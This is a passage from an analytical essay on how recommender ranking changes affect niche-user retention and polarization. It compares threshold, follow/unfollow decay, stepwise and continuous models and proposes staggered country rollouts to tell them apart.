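Here r is how often niche users visit compared with majority users, and s measures how similar the two groups look to the recommender. If r is 1 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 67%, so a platform with a 60% majority keeps both groups. If an unpopular ranking change then halves niche users' visits while s stays the same, the threshold falls to 50%, and niche users continue to leave even if the company undoes the change. Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service, where listeners with niche tastes left disproportionately. This is consistent with the model, but many gradual processes would also produce it.

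A simpler explanation for why an effect persists is that people keep following the accounts they found during the ranking change. This requires no threshold if people follow new accounts quickly and unfollow them slowly. It also has better evidence, since switching X's ranking off barely reversed the effects of switching it on. If the time constant (τ) is two months for following and 24 months for unfollowing, a ranking change that lasts three months reaches 78% of its full effect, and 47% of the full effect remains a year after the change ends.

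Other effects fade quickly. When Musk's posts got their apparent boost, the number of new people quoting them rose suddenly, then returned to its earlier trend within days. Some effects may fade even while the ranking stays the same. In *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), most simulated societies that ended in consensus first became polarized for a time. A survey during that phase would record a real increase in polarization but give a misleading impression of where the society was heading.

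### Telling the two views apart

The best argument for the stepwise view is that a sudden change can have a gradual effect. A company could change its ranking objective in January and thereby cause hostility to climb steadily for the next 18 months. On this view, the lack of a jump in public opinion is weak evidence against a sudden cause, because delay would have hidden the jump.

The continuous view is strongest at explaining what happens between the famous launches, as models retrain, small launches accumulate and people spend more time on feeds. Clementson describes ranking as gradually changing what people post, which requires a continuing reward but no major launch. On this view, even if Facebook had never launched MSI, its ranking might have ended up similar through dozens of changes that nobody leaked.

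If the stepwise view is right, the slope of an outcome should change soon after a major release and not at other times, whereas if the continuous view is right, the slope should be about the same before and after the release. To tell which is right, researchers need data at intervals much shorter than τ, ideally daily for feeds, weekly for what publishers post and monthly for attitudes. The American surveys that Germano and colleagues used are too far apart to show whether opinion jumped in January, changed slope in March or had been drifting since the autumn.

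Releasing a change in different countries at different times gives a better test. For example, a change might eventually raise an outcome by ten points, with a τ of six months, and be released in three countries of equal size in January, July and the following January. The alternative is a steady drift of five points a year in all three countries.

| Points above the starting level | First country | Second country | Third country | Average |
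|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, after 6 months | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Drift, after 6 months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Step, after 12 months | 8.6 | 6.3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Drift, after 12 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The worldwide average is almost the same under both views, so charting it would not distinguish them. Country-level data would, because under the stepwise view countries diverge in the order in which they got the change. That order would have to be random, as in any trial across countries.

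If there is a threshold, the same release might transform a country already close to it and do almost nothing in another, so the average effect would describe neither. Researchers would need to measure conditions in each country before the release and keep measuring for years, since change in these models is slowest near the threshold.
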